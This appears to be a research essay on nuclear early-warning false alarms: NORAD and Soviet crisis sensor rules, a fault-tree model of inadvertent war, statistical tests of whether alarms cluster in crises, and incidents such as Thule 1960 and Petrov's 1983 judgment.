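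The label "high confidence" made this worse because it didn't show which two sources it was based on. A president who heard those words in a crisis might assume that satellites and radars agreed, and so count the crisis twice. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, described an operational system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, quotes Butler and adds that planners had assigned vital targets to missiles that would survive only if they were launched on warning.

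Blair and Steinbruner (1991) objected more generally, in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, that societies set strict safety standards for improbable disasters such as a reactor meltdown but had applied such standards to nuclear forces only in peacetime operations. The two-of-three formula fits this objection because the safeguard against a faulty sensor was weakest when a mistake was most likely to lead to war.

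It is uncertain how firmly NORAD followed the formula. Blair based the book on discussions with American and Russian experts, and the words "in effect" suggest that he was describing working practice rather than quoting a regulation. Marsh's thesis supports the peacetime half of the formula but assumes peacetime throughout. No superpower crisis has tested the crisis half. Barrett and colleagues date the modern procedures to about 1975, and the only later American DEFCON 3 alert they list came on 11 September 2001.

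### What changed on the Soviet side

Outsiders know less about Soviet crisis procedures. Barrett and colleagues rely on *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 2001 book edited by Podvig. According to the passages they quote, putting the forces on high alert would probably also switch the battle management system from regular duty to "combat mode". A satellite signal normally helps to activate the network through which the leaders send their commands, but in combat mode the signal "may not play such a significant role".

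A radar alarm alone could also produce a "missile attack" signal, though the criteria for identifying targets might then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer. Both countries thus seem to have relaxed the requirement for two kinds of sensor as tension rose, but the Soviet or Russian procedure set a higher standard for the remaining sensor. Blair describes no such adjustment in NORAD's formula.

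Russian doctrine also had a rough parallel to the American rule on outages. In a crisis, it allowed leaders to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command systems. An attack on a radar is much clearer than an unexplained outage, but officers would still have to tell the two apart.

One Soviet proposal would have made automatic retaliation depend on political context. Podvig cites documents from the 1980s that discuss activating an automatic retaliation system during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary it was on. Once activated, the system would have launched missiles if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

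The danger of a relaxed sensor rule depended on how Moscow would have responded to the resulting alarm, and Blair and Podvig disagree about that. Blair argues that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. In his view, neither side could safely wait until after an attack to retaliate, because a few weapons could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. If he is right, a false alarm in a crisis could have led directly to a launch.

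Podvig thinks the leaders would have sent only the preliminary command at that point, and he gives several reasons why Moscow did not rely on launch on warning. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars were too close to home to give leaders much time to decide, and satellites added little time. Soviet planners also needed only a small part of their force to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire back while an attack was still arriving, but the procedure still relied on detecting the first explosions.

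Other specialists leave the question more open. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that American officials usually preferred to stress retaliation after an attack, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly stated a similar strategy. An article from the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning among the responses that the Cold War produced and finds no reason to believe it is absent from current strategies.

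The dispute is partly about words, because Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning. The remaining disagreement is over whether the leaders would have relied on that ability. His account explains the design of the preliminary command better, since a state that planned to launch at once would have had less need for an intermediate step. But it describes the intended procedure, so it cannot show what frightened leaders who were able to launch would have done in a crisis.

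### Turning the rules into a fault tree

Barrett and colleagues built these crisis rules into a mathematical model of inadvertent war, a war in which one country launches because it wrongly believes the other already has. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces a disaster back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some branches require several failures to occur together, while any one of several is enough for others.

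In the model, a false alarm in calm times must pass through the upper two conferences before the leaders can decide to launch. In a crisis, an alarm that has only led to a Missile Display Conference can also reach the leaders if nobody has explained the signal before the time for a decision runs out. This second route represents both the alarm from a single sensor and the unexplained outage. A nuclear explosion set off by terrorists could also start the sequence at any time, if one government mistook it for an attack by the other. The model applies the same structure to both countries.

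The chance that a signal remains unexplained for too long is

*e*^(−*w* ÷ *y*)

where *w* is the number of minutes available and *y* is the average number of minutes that officers need to explain a signal. The most likely value of *y* in the model is 3.5. With 20.25 minutes to decide about a land-based missile, only 0.3% of signals would remain unexplained. With 3.25 minutes to decide about a submarine's missile, 40% would. At the middle rate of 149 display conferences a year, an American crisis of 13 to 30 days would include between 5 and 12 of them. Most of the additional danger in a crisis therefore comes from apparent attacks by submarines.

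Barrett and colleagues ran the model under two assumptions about calm periods. In "Danger Calm", leaders might launch in response to a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", they would believe an alarm only during a crisis. The table gives the yearly probability that either country launches by mistake.

| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2% | 1% |
| Median estimate | 0.9% | 0.3% |
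| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep their submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The averages put about half the total risk in crises, but the medians suggest a share nearer to a third. The model's inputs imply that the two countries are in crisis for only about 14 hours a year on average, so a day of crisis carries several hundred times the risk of a calm day. The bottom row shows how much of the risk comes from lack of time. Moving the submarines away cuts the median risk in Safe Calm by nine-tenths, even though it changes neither the number of false alarms nor the rule for believing them.

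### Which inputs were guesses

The false-alarm counts are real data, though they are old and come from the United States. Very little evidence supports most of the inputs that describe politics or human decisions.

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Martin Hellman's count of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
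| Display conferences in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records for 1977–1983 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | One-third on average | One case, in Russia in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |
| Chance that an apparent attack is from land and not from submarines | Anything from 0 to 100% | No firm data |

The single case is a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in January 1995. Barrett and colleagues accepted the usual story that President Yeltsin considered a nuclear response and decided against it. Blair later reported the account of a Russian general who had been on duty, in which officers called off the alarm before anyone contacted Yeltsin, who then re-enacted the event to look tough. Podvig also doubts that the leaders' terminals were active that day.

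If the sceptics are right, the model loses its only evidence about how leaders behave. It starts by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, and *n* harmless cases then bring the average probability down to 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Without the 1995 case, the average for calm times would rise from one-third to one-half, even though the supposed close call would never have happened. Oddly, a lower rate of false alarms also does not reduce the estimated risk in proportion, because fewer harmless alarms mean less evidence that officers can recognise them.

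Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular figures. They note that 37 years without such a war would be a statistical reason to reject an average estimate above 8% a year, which is a weak test. Dividing the model's average crisis risk by its average rate of crises is a more telling check. It gives about one mistaken launch for every three crises, which seems very high. This result follows largely from treating a leader's decision in a crisis as a coin toss, and the one comparable crisis on record, in 1962, is too little evidence to refute it.

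The model is therefore a poor guide to how likely an inadvertent war is. It is more useful for showing how the parts of the system interact, especially how much more dangerous short warning times become once a single unexplained signal is enough.

### What is public about the rules today

Public sources show that the United States still considers context when assessing alarms, but not how much weight it gives that context. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, writes that NORAD assesses satellite and radar data "in the context of the prevailing geostrategic intelligence". He does not say how much that intelligence counts or whether one sensor is enough in a crisis. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed for the Nautilus Institute defines strategic warning, but the definition does not establish how officers should combine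 such warning with an alarm. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s.

In a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence about four minutes after a Russian launch. According to Marsh's older figures, radar would not have detected a land-based missile by then. If both timings are right, the first report depends on satellites and on what the teams already believe about Russian intentions. The president could still launch on warning, an option the Obama administration's 2013 guidance preserved, as Blair points out.

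Blair also gives an example of context making crews more cautious. In the 1990s, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not do the same for its Minuteman crews, because it might lose the missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed.

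Russia has published more about when it might launch than about how it would judge an alarm. Its doctrine already covered "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch, and in 2024 Russia added data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that the text does not explicitly require the incoming weapons to be nuclear. It is not known whether the command procedures have changed to match, or whether combat mode still reduces the role of the satellites. Podvig suspects the basic procedure is still the Soviet one, because the geography that made launch on warning so risky for Moscow has not changed.

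## Whether false alarms cluster in tense periods

The crisis rules at NORAD and in Moscow gave a single alarm more weight, which would be even more dangerous if crises also made false alarms more common. People who say that false alarms cluster in tense periods may mean that more of them occur, that more of them are recorded, or that officers and leaders believe them more readily. Only the first would make an alarm weaker evidence of an attack.

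Much of the literature is about how readily leaders believe an alarm. RAND says it is "generally assumed" that the risk of nuclear use is higher in a crisis, partly because leaders may be more disposed to launch in response to an apparent attack. Barrett and colleagues built their model on this assumption. It could be true even if the sensors worked exactly as they do in calm times.

### What NORAD counted

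Marsh reprinted the annual figures that NORAD released for 1977 to 1983. The published range of 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year covers only those that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. It excludes routine conferences, of which NORAD held between 1,009 and 3,815 a year.

Hart and Goldwater give a much larger total, 3,703, but it counts routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, not apparent attacks. Each conference followed either a physical event that a sensor detected or a change in a sensor's position or settings. In the same eighteen months, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats and four Threat Assessment Conferences. The 3,703 excludes computer and communications errors. NORAD kept no record of these before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year.

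| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences | US–Soviet relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 | Arms talks continue |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 | Arms talks continue, with disputes over Africa |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | SALT II arms treaty in June, Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 | US grain embargo and Olympic boycott |
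| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 | Reagan takes office, martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 | US sanctions over Poland, new arms talks |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 | Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, new US missiles reach Europe |

Even the Threat Assessment Conferences are hard to count. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that a computer mistake in a radar system on 21 June 1978 had led to "the third such Threat Assessment Call this year". NORAD's figure for the whole of 1978 is two, but the White House and NORAD may have been counting different things.

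### Rising counts and worsening relations

The number of conferences on possible threats rose every year, almost sixfold overall, while relations between the two governments got worse. The increase is far too large to be chance, but Marsh gives three reasons for it besides worsening relations. Operators were using new, more sensitive sensors that needed continual testing and calibration. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also revised the criteria for calling a conference. The extra Soviet tests may have been related to the arms race, but better sensors and new criteria could have raised the count even if relations had been excellent.

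The increases match political tension only loosely. The number of events classed as possible threats rose by 63% in 1978, when arms talks were still under way, but by only 17% in 1983, one of the worst years of the late Cold War. It nearly doubled in 1980, the first full year after the invasion of Afghanistan. If nervous officers had caused that jump, the share of events they classed as possible threats should have risen. It fell from 4.8% to 3.8%, because routine conferences increased even faster.

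The Threat Assessment Conferences do not follow tension either, since there were none from 1981 to 1983. If the six conferences had been spread randomly over the seven years, there would have been about a 3.5% chance of none in the last three. A change in procedure is a more likely explanation than luck. In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs twice issued new instructions for confirming a warning before moving any forces, according to a command history in the National Security Archive's collection. Marsh wrote in 1985 that if the sensor site detected nothing, NORAD's commander would now probably stop the process before it reached a Threat Assessment Conference.

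The two alarms of June 1980 show how much this count depends on the officers' response. On 6 June the computers produced information "almost identical" to that of 3 June, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but this time officers handled it without a Threat Assessment Conference. The same fault produced two alarms but only one entry in the last column of NORAD's figures.

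Annual totals also cannot show what happens during a two-week crisis, and these seven years included no confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. The only evidence about such crises is the history of particular incidents.

### The Suez crisis of 1956

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, investigated American nuclear accidents and false warnings in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published Alan Phillips's list of twenty mishaps, for which he used Sagan's book to settle disagreements between sources.

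The earliest entry is for 5 November 1956. British and French forces were attacking Egypt, and the Soviet government had warned that it might fire rockets at London and Paris. That night, the American military headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports:

- Unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey. They were a flight of swans.
- A hundred Soviet MiG fighters were over Syria. A much smaller number were escorting Syria's president home from Moscow.
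- Someone had shot down a British bomber over Syria. Phillips attributes its loss to mechanical trouble.
- The Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. It was on a scheduled exercise.

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes. But only the report caused by swans could have been a sensor error, and only if it came from radar. The fighters and the fleet were real, and people misjudged their number or purpose. Accounts of the incident also differ. In the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, another version of the list, the reports go to NORAD, which did not exist until 1957.

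The forces on both sides were unusually active that autumn. Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, uses newly declassified files to reconstruct their movements. In August the Soviet Union sent 60 medium bombers and 35 light ones to Hungary, Poland and East Germany. American intelligence generally could not tell which aircraft were equipped for nuclear weapons, because the two versions looked the same from outside. In September the Soviet armed forces cancelled all leave. CIA analysts thought this was a signal to Britain and France over Suez, and apparently did not connect it with the growing unrest in Poland. At the height of the crisis the United States sent 72 bombers, half of them carrying nuclear weapons, on an operation in the Arctic.

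The 1956 Suez crisis is a good example of a crisis producing more activity for observers to misread. It provides little evidence about whether warning sensors fail more often in a crisis, because the missile-warning network came later.

### October 1962

Eleven of the twenty entries on Phillips's list concern the Cuban missile crisis. Most of them are accidents or risky decisions, such as a navigation error by a reconnaissance pilot or a test launch that went ahead on schedule. In another, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and a car raced onto the runway to stop them.

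Two of the eleven are clear false alarms of a missile attack, both on 28 October. Shortly before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD put its whole command on alert, then learned that nothing had exploded at the predicted time.

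The second false alarm came that afternoon from a radar at Laredo, Texas, which had just begun operating. Its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD wrongly attributed the warning to Moorestown, a station it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. There was no sign of an impact by the time the report reached NORAD's commander, and officers put little trust in it.

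In both cases the radar had detected a real object. The operators at Laredo misidentified it, while those at Moorestown were also seeing simulated data. Two days earlier, the Moorestown operators had briefly worried about an American Titan missile on a test flight from Florida. Their radar was working properly, but nobody had told them about the launch.

A fourth episode is much less certain. A Soviet spacecraft exploded in orbit on 24 October, and the British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote in 1968 that the Americans had mistaken the explosion for a massive missile attack. Phillips notes that NORAD's logs for those days remain classified, which makes the story hard to check.

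### November 1979 and June 1980

The best-known American false alarms after 1962 did not come during a confrontation with Moscow. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and three other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

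The alarm came nearly five months after Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, and about six weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Relations were already deteriorating, but the two countries were not in a nuclear crisis. Officials told reporters that officers had treated the warning "skeptically", according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). At least ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

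Relations were worse by June 1980, when the NORAD circuit failed, yet the response was milder in some ways. No fighters took off, and the president's aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that many officers took this alarm less seriously because the displays showed no consistent attack. In November the displays had shown the kind of attack the officers had trained for. The staff had also learned from the first alarm. In these two cases, at least, the realism of the display and recent experience seem to have mattered more than the state of relations.

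Neither fault had a political cause. According to the command history, the circuit "simply wore out", though Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not reproduce the failure in tests.

Even the most famous anecdote about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 and was a minute from waking Carter when another call cancelled the warning. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, moved the call to 3 June 1980 after new documents appeared. The later date fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. Gates also wrote that Brzezinski was told of 2,200 missiles, a number a circuit turning zeros into twos could easily produce.

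The November 1979 alarm and the 1962 alarm at Moorestown both arose because operators saw simulated data alongside real data, which can happen in any year. They differed in how quickly other sensors could expose the mistake. In 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars and ended the alert in about six minutes. In 1962, the radars that should have checked Moorestown's report were not running, so NORAD had to wait to see whether Tampa was hit.

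### How a crisis could cause more false alarms

The events of 1962 suggest that a crisis could make false alarms more common or harder to dismiss by rushing equipment into service and diverting staff. The United States put radars into full operation while they were still under construction, which is how a station with inexperienced staff at Laredo came to report attacks. Moorestown would normally have received notice of the satellite's passage, but the facility that provided such notices had other work during the crisis.

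Forces on alert also give the other side more to misread. Ten days into the crisis, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a missile in a previously scheduled test. By then the other missiles at the base carried nuclear warheads. Soviet observers probably knew about the warheads but could not have known that this launch was only a test. (Phillips calls the missile a Titan, but Sagan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), says it was an Atlas.) In the same week, the head of Britain's Bomber Command extended a readiness exercise because of the crisis, and later brought his nuclear forces to 15 minutes' notice. Neither the prime minister nor the defence minister had authorised this, but Soviet intelligence could easily have seen it as part of a joint plan for war.

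Exercises can cause alarms outside a crisis too. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that one missile's possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A more recent Russian exercise set off an attack alarm at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, according to Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms*. If governments hold more exercises when relations are bad, such alarms should become more frequent.

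However, leaders sometimes respond to danger by reducing military activity. Eisenhower stopped reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border in August 1956 and let them resume gradually six days later. During the Cuban crisis, American commanders ordered U-2 reconnaissance pilots to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace, though one strayed over Siberia. British prime minister Harold Macmillan and NATO's supreme commander agreed not to put the alliance on alert, but several of the commander's subordinates raised their own forces' readiness. After the Titan scare at Moorestown, new orders required test sites to warn the radar stations before a launch. These measures should have left less to misread, so the net effect of a crisis on false alarms is not obvious.

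The age of the equipment is another complication. Phillips observes that new systems tend to give more false alarms, as with the moon echoes of 1960. The Soviet satellites that reported American missiles in September 1983 were also new. The radars of October 1962 were new and operating in a crisis, so either could explain an increase in errors.

### Why crises dominate the record

More than half of Phillips's list comes from the Cuban crisis, which lasted about a thousandth of the period the list covers, 1956 to 1995. Phillips chose the entries to illustrate the danger of accidental war, and an error during a crisis illustrates it better than the same error in a quiet week. The same concentration in a random sample of accidents would be overwhelming evidence of clustering.

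Historians also study crises more closely than calmer periods, interviewing participants, pressing for the release of documents and reading the logs. Even so, the false warnings of October 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. The National Security Archive notes that any significant incidents in the years just afterwards have yet to come to light. A period with few published false alarms may therefore be one that nobody has examined.

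Much appears to be missing from the public record of false alarms. The Archive's 2012 collection revealed a previously unknown false alert on 28 May 1980, though its details are still secret. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", a remark quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Some incidents may never have been reported outside the unit involved. Phillips suspects that people kept quiet to avoid blame or protect their unit's reputation.

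A crisis could distort the original records in either direction. Senior officers who are awake and in constant contact may hear about minor faults they would otherwise miss. But crews who are busy preparing for war may have less time to write reports. Without the logs, no one can tell which effect is stronger.

### Alarms that coincide with a crisis by chance

If false alarms are common enough, a long crisis will include some by chance, even if they are no more frequent than in calm periods. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's figures to estimate this risk for a country ready to launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

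As Barrett and colleagues explain, Wallace and his co-authors estimated the chance of a serious alarm that officers fail to resolve in time, which would put leaders under great pressure to fire. The estimate does not cover the chance of a launch or how often crises happen, so it cannot be read as a yearly risk of war.

A simple calculation shows how such a figure can arise without any clustering. If false alarms come at random, the chance that at least one stays unresolved for too long is

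1 − *e*^(−*n* × *u*)

where *n* is the average number of alarms in a crisis and *u* is the fraction that officers cannot explain in time. At NORAD's 1980 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 conferences on possible threats. The chance reaches 50% if officers fail to explain 1 in 18 of them in time.

The result is sensitive to the choice of year. With the same crisis and the same fraction unresolved, the 1977 rate gives an 18% chance and the 1983 rate gives 69%. The result also assumes that every conference on a possible threat could trigger a war. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey on this point, because NORAD did not count these conferences as false alarms. She counted only events that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, which happened about once a year.

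Real clustering would add to the danger. In this example, the chance of an unresolved alarm would rise from 50% to 75% if the crisis doubled the alarm rate, and to almost 88% if it tripled the rate. Coincidental timing could also make the response more dangerous without increasing the number of alarms. Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results if they had come during a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension, because officers might have been jumpier.

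### What a proper test would need

To test for clustering, a statistician would need a log of the date and cause of every false alarm over many years, under a definition that did not change. The log would also need to include how many sensors were operating and how many missile tests and exercises they observed. Otherwise, an increase in the number of radars could look like an increase in their error rate. Each alarm would have to be recorded separately from the officers' response, since an alarm can be left out of NORAD's most serious category just because someone handled it calmly.

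The statistician would need to decide which days counted as a crisis before looking at the alarms, because that choice affects which alarms are included. The Cuban crisis lasted 13 days by the usual reckoning, but Barrett and colleagues note that American forces were on heightened alert for 30. On 2 November 1962, after the 13 days but within the 30, the CIA received a telephone signal that it had arranged with Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, to warn of an imminent attack. This strategic warning was false, and Soviet police had arrested Penkovsky eleven days earlier. Phillips counts a bomber's navigation error from August, before either period began, among his crisis events.

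Some alarms also cluster for reasons unrelated to politics. The alarm of 6 June 1980 occurred because NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. Counting the two as independent events would exaggerate the evidence that alarms were unusually likely that week. Alarms may also cause tension as well as result from it. Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow found the reply unsatisfactory. A correlation between alarms and bad relations could partly reflect such quarrels.

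Whether the two false alarms of 28 October 1962 were unusual depends on how often such alarms normally occurred. There were six Threat Assessment Conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. If serious alarms had been equally rare in 1962, the chance of two or more during the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would have been about 1 in 2,200. If the newer radars of 1962 normally produced one a month, the chance would have been about 7%. Choosing between these figures would require a count of alarms from the ordinary weeks of that year.

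Preparations for the Cuban crisis helped cause the false alarm at Laredo and removed checks that could have ended the one at Moorestown sooner. But the known record cannot show whether crises typically raise the rate of false alarms, or by how much. Phillips lists no false missile warning from the American nuclear alert of October 1973.

That absence is also weak evidence, because serious alarms are rare. If they normally happen once a year, a 13-day crisis would still have a 70% chance of having none even if the rate rose tenfold. A daily log of conferences on possible threats would be much more informative. At 149 conferences a year, an ordinary 13-day period would have about five, and a crisis that doubled the rate would have about eleven. Counting ten or more as evidence of clustering would detect the doubling about 60% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false positive if there was no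 clustering. NORAD has probably kept the dates, since Marsh describes a permanent record of every launch it detects.

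## Alarms that political context helped to dismiss and alarms it made believable

The best evidence of how people on duty used what they knew about politics comes from a few incidents in which operators, investigators or historians have described the sensor reading, relations between the countries involved and the decision made. Counts of alarms cannot show this. In three of the six incidents below, officers dismissed an alarm of a nuclear attack. In the other three, air-defence crews mistook an airliner for a military threat and shot it down.

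| Incident | What the sensors showed | What the political context suggested | What the operators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Objects rising over the horizon, with no predicted impact points | Bad relations, but the Soviet leader was in New York | False alarm |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Five missile launches from the United States | A very tense year, but no fighting | False alarm |
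| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One large rocket resembling a submarine's missile | Good relations | No attack |
| Korean airliner, 1 September 1983 | A large jet heading for Kamchatka | American spying, in the same tense year | Reconnaissance plane |
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | An aircraft climbing steadily, with a civilian transponder code | An Iranian attack, during a gun battle | Attacking fighter |
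| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 | An object near Tehran, on a false bearing | American retaliation | Cruise missile |

### A moonrise over Greenland

The Thule radar had been in service for five days when the rising moon set it off on 5 October 1960. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account of the radar network, the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%. That figure could not have allowed for echoes from the moon, because the system's designers had not considered them.

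*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, attributes the dismissal of the alarm to the lack of predicted impact points, as does the Air Defense Command. The computers were supposed to calculate where each missile would land, but this time they produced no result. They showed no point of origin either, according to Time's *Television Actuals*, an item about a televised re-creation of the night. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week for a session of the United Nations, and in a popular version of the story, the officers at NORAD reasoned that Moscow was unlikely to attack the United States while he was there. The inference is sensible, but the official histories do not mention it.

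The moon's slow rise was another clue, but it came too late to be useful. The radar watched two fan-shaped zones of sky, one above the other, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower to the upper, which is too slow for a missile. The network gave only about 15 minutes' warning, so in a real attack warheads could have landed before officers could make this check.

Accounts also differ about the mood. Wright found some that describe the staff calmly checking the system and others that describe a "sense of panic". In Time's version, officers were thinking of advising Washington to retaliate, but that comes from a television drama.

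Khrushchev's visit may well have reassured people, but there is no sign in these histories that the decision depended on it. It was also only one of the political facts available. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and a summit in Paris had collapsed over the incident. An officer inclined to believe the alarm could have cited those events and blamed the missing impact points on early faults in a new computer.

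### Two verdicts in September 1983

According to Chatham House, a British research institute, relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis by the autumn of 1983. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March and announced a missile-defence programme two weeks later.

On 1 September, Soviet controllers were tracking an American reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747, off course because of an autopilot error, crossed its path on the radar. They lost track of the American plane and mistook the airliner for it. A fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported flashing lights, but the controllers saw no reason to reconsider and ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died.

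Twenty-five days later, the crew at a Soviet satellite control centre south-west of Moscow had to judge a much more serious alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. The computer indicated one missile launch from the United States, then four more, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Petrov nevertheless told the command centre above him that he thought the alarm was false. An investigating commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

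Podvig takes Petrov's reasons from an account Petrov gave to the journalist David Hoffman. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. Chatham House adds that he had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because the system was not technically capable of that much certainty.

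Operators could look at the picture from the satellites' sensors as well as the computer's assessment, but accounts of this visual check differ. Podvig writes that it did not confirm the launches, whereas Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented it. A clear view showing no missiles would have been evidence against an attack, but if the crew could not see, they had no visual evidence either way and Petrov had to rely more on his expectations.

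### What a machine would have made of the 1983 alarm

In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021), the German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann use the Petrov incident to compare human and automated decisions. They suggest that a machine going by the facts might have been more likely to judge the attack real and begin a response. They say that Petrov prevented a catastrophe by going against both the data and his instructions. They mention the tense politics of the time, including the Korean airliner and the American missiles about to arrive in Europe, but it is unclear whether "the facts" include these or only the satellite data.

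If they mean only the satellite data, they are right about the assessment, because a machine did classify the attack as real. The system's designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, according to Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). The algorithm produced this wrong assessment without any information about politics.

Podvig's evidence casts more doubt on the idea that Petrov averted a catastrophe. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not stop it and could only add his opinion. There were at least three levels of assessment above his centre, and Podvig found no evidence that any of them was ready to accept the alarm as real. He thinks they would probably have rejected it even without Petrov's report. If they had not, the most they would have done was send the preliminary command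 and wait for nuclear explosions.

Two other incidents support Podvig's view of the higher command. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. Warning of an apparent missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent a false order for combat alert to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed. Soviet officers were evidently used to disbelieving their equipment. But neither incident happened in a year as tense as 1983. Podvig also describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, and his finding that nobody was preparing to act rests partly on the absence of documents.

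The two sides also address different questions. Bläsius and Siekmann ask what a machine in Petrov's place would have concluded, while Podvig asks what would have happened if Petrov had reached the same conclusion. Even if Podvig is entirely right about the Soviet command system, a machine could still have judged the alarm to be real.

### One context, two opposite readings

Chatham House argues that the tension of 1983 made the alarm more credible, because Soviet leaders had feared an unprovoked attack for years. The KGB was running a programme, RYAN, to look for signs of one. Petrov knew about the tension and still found a surprise attack implausible.

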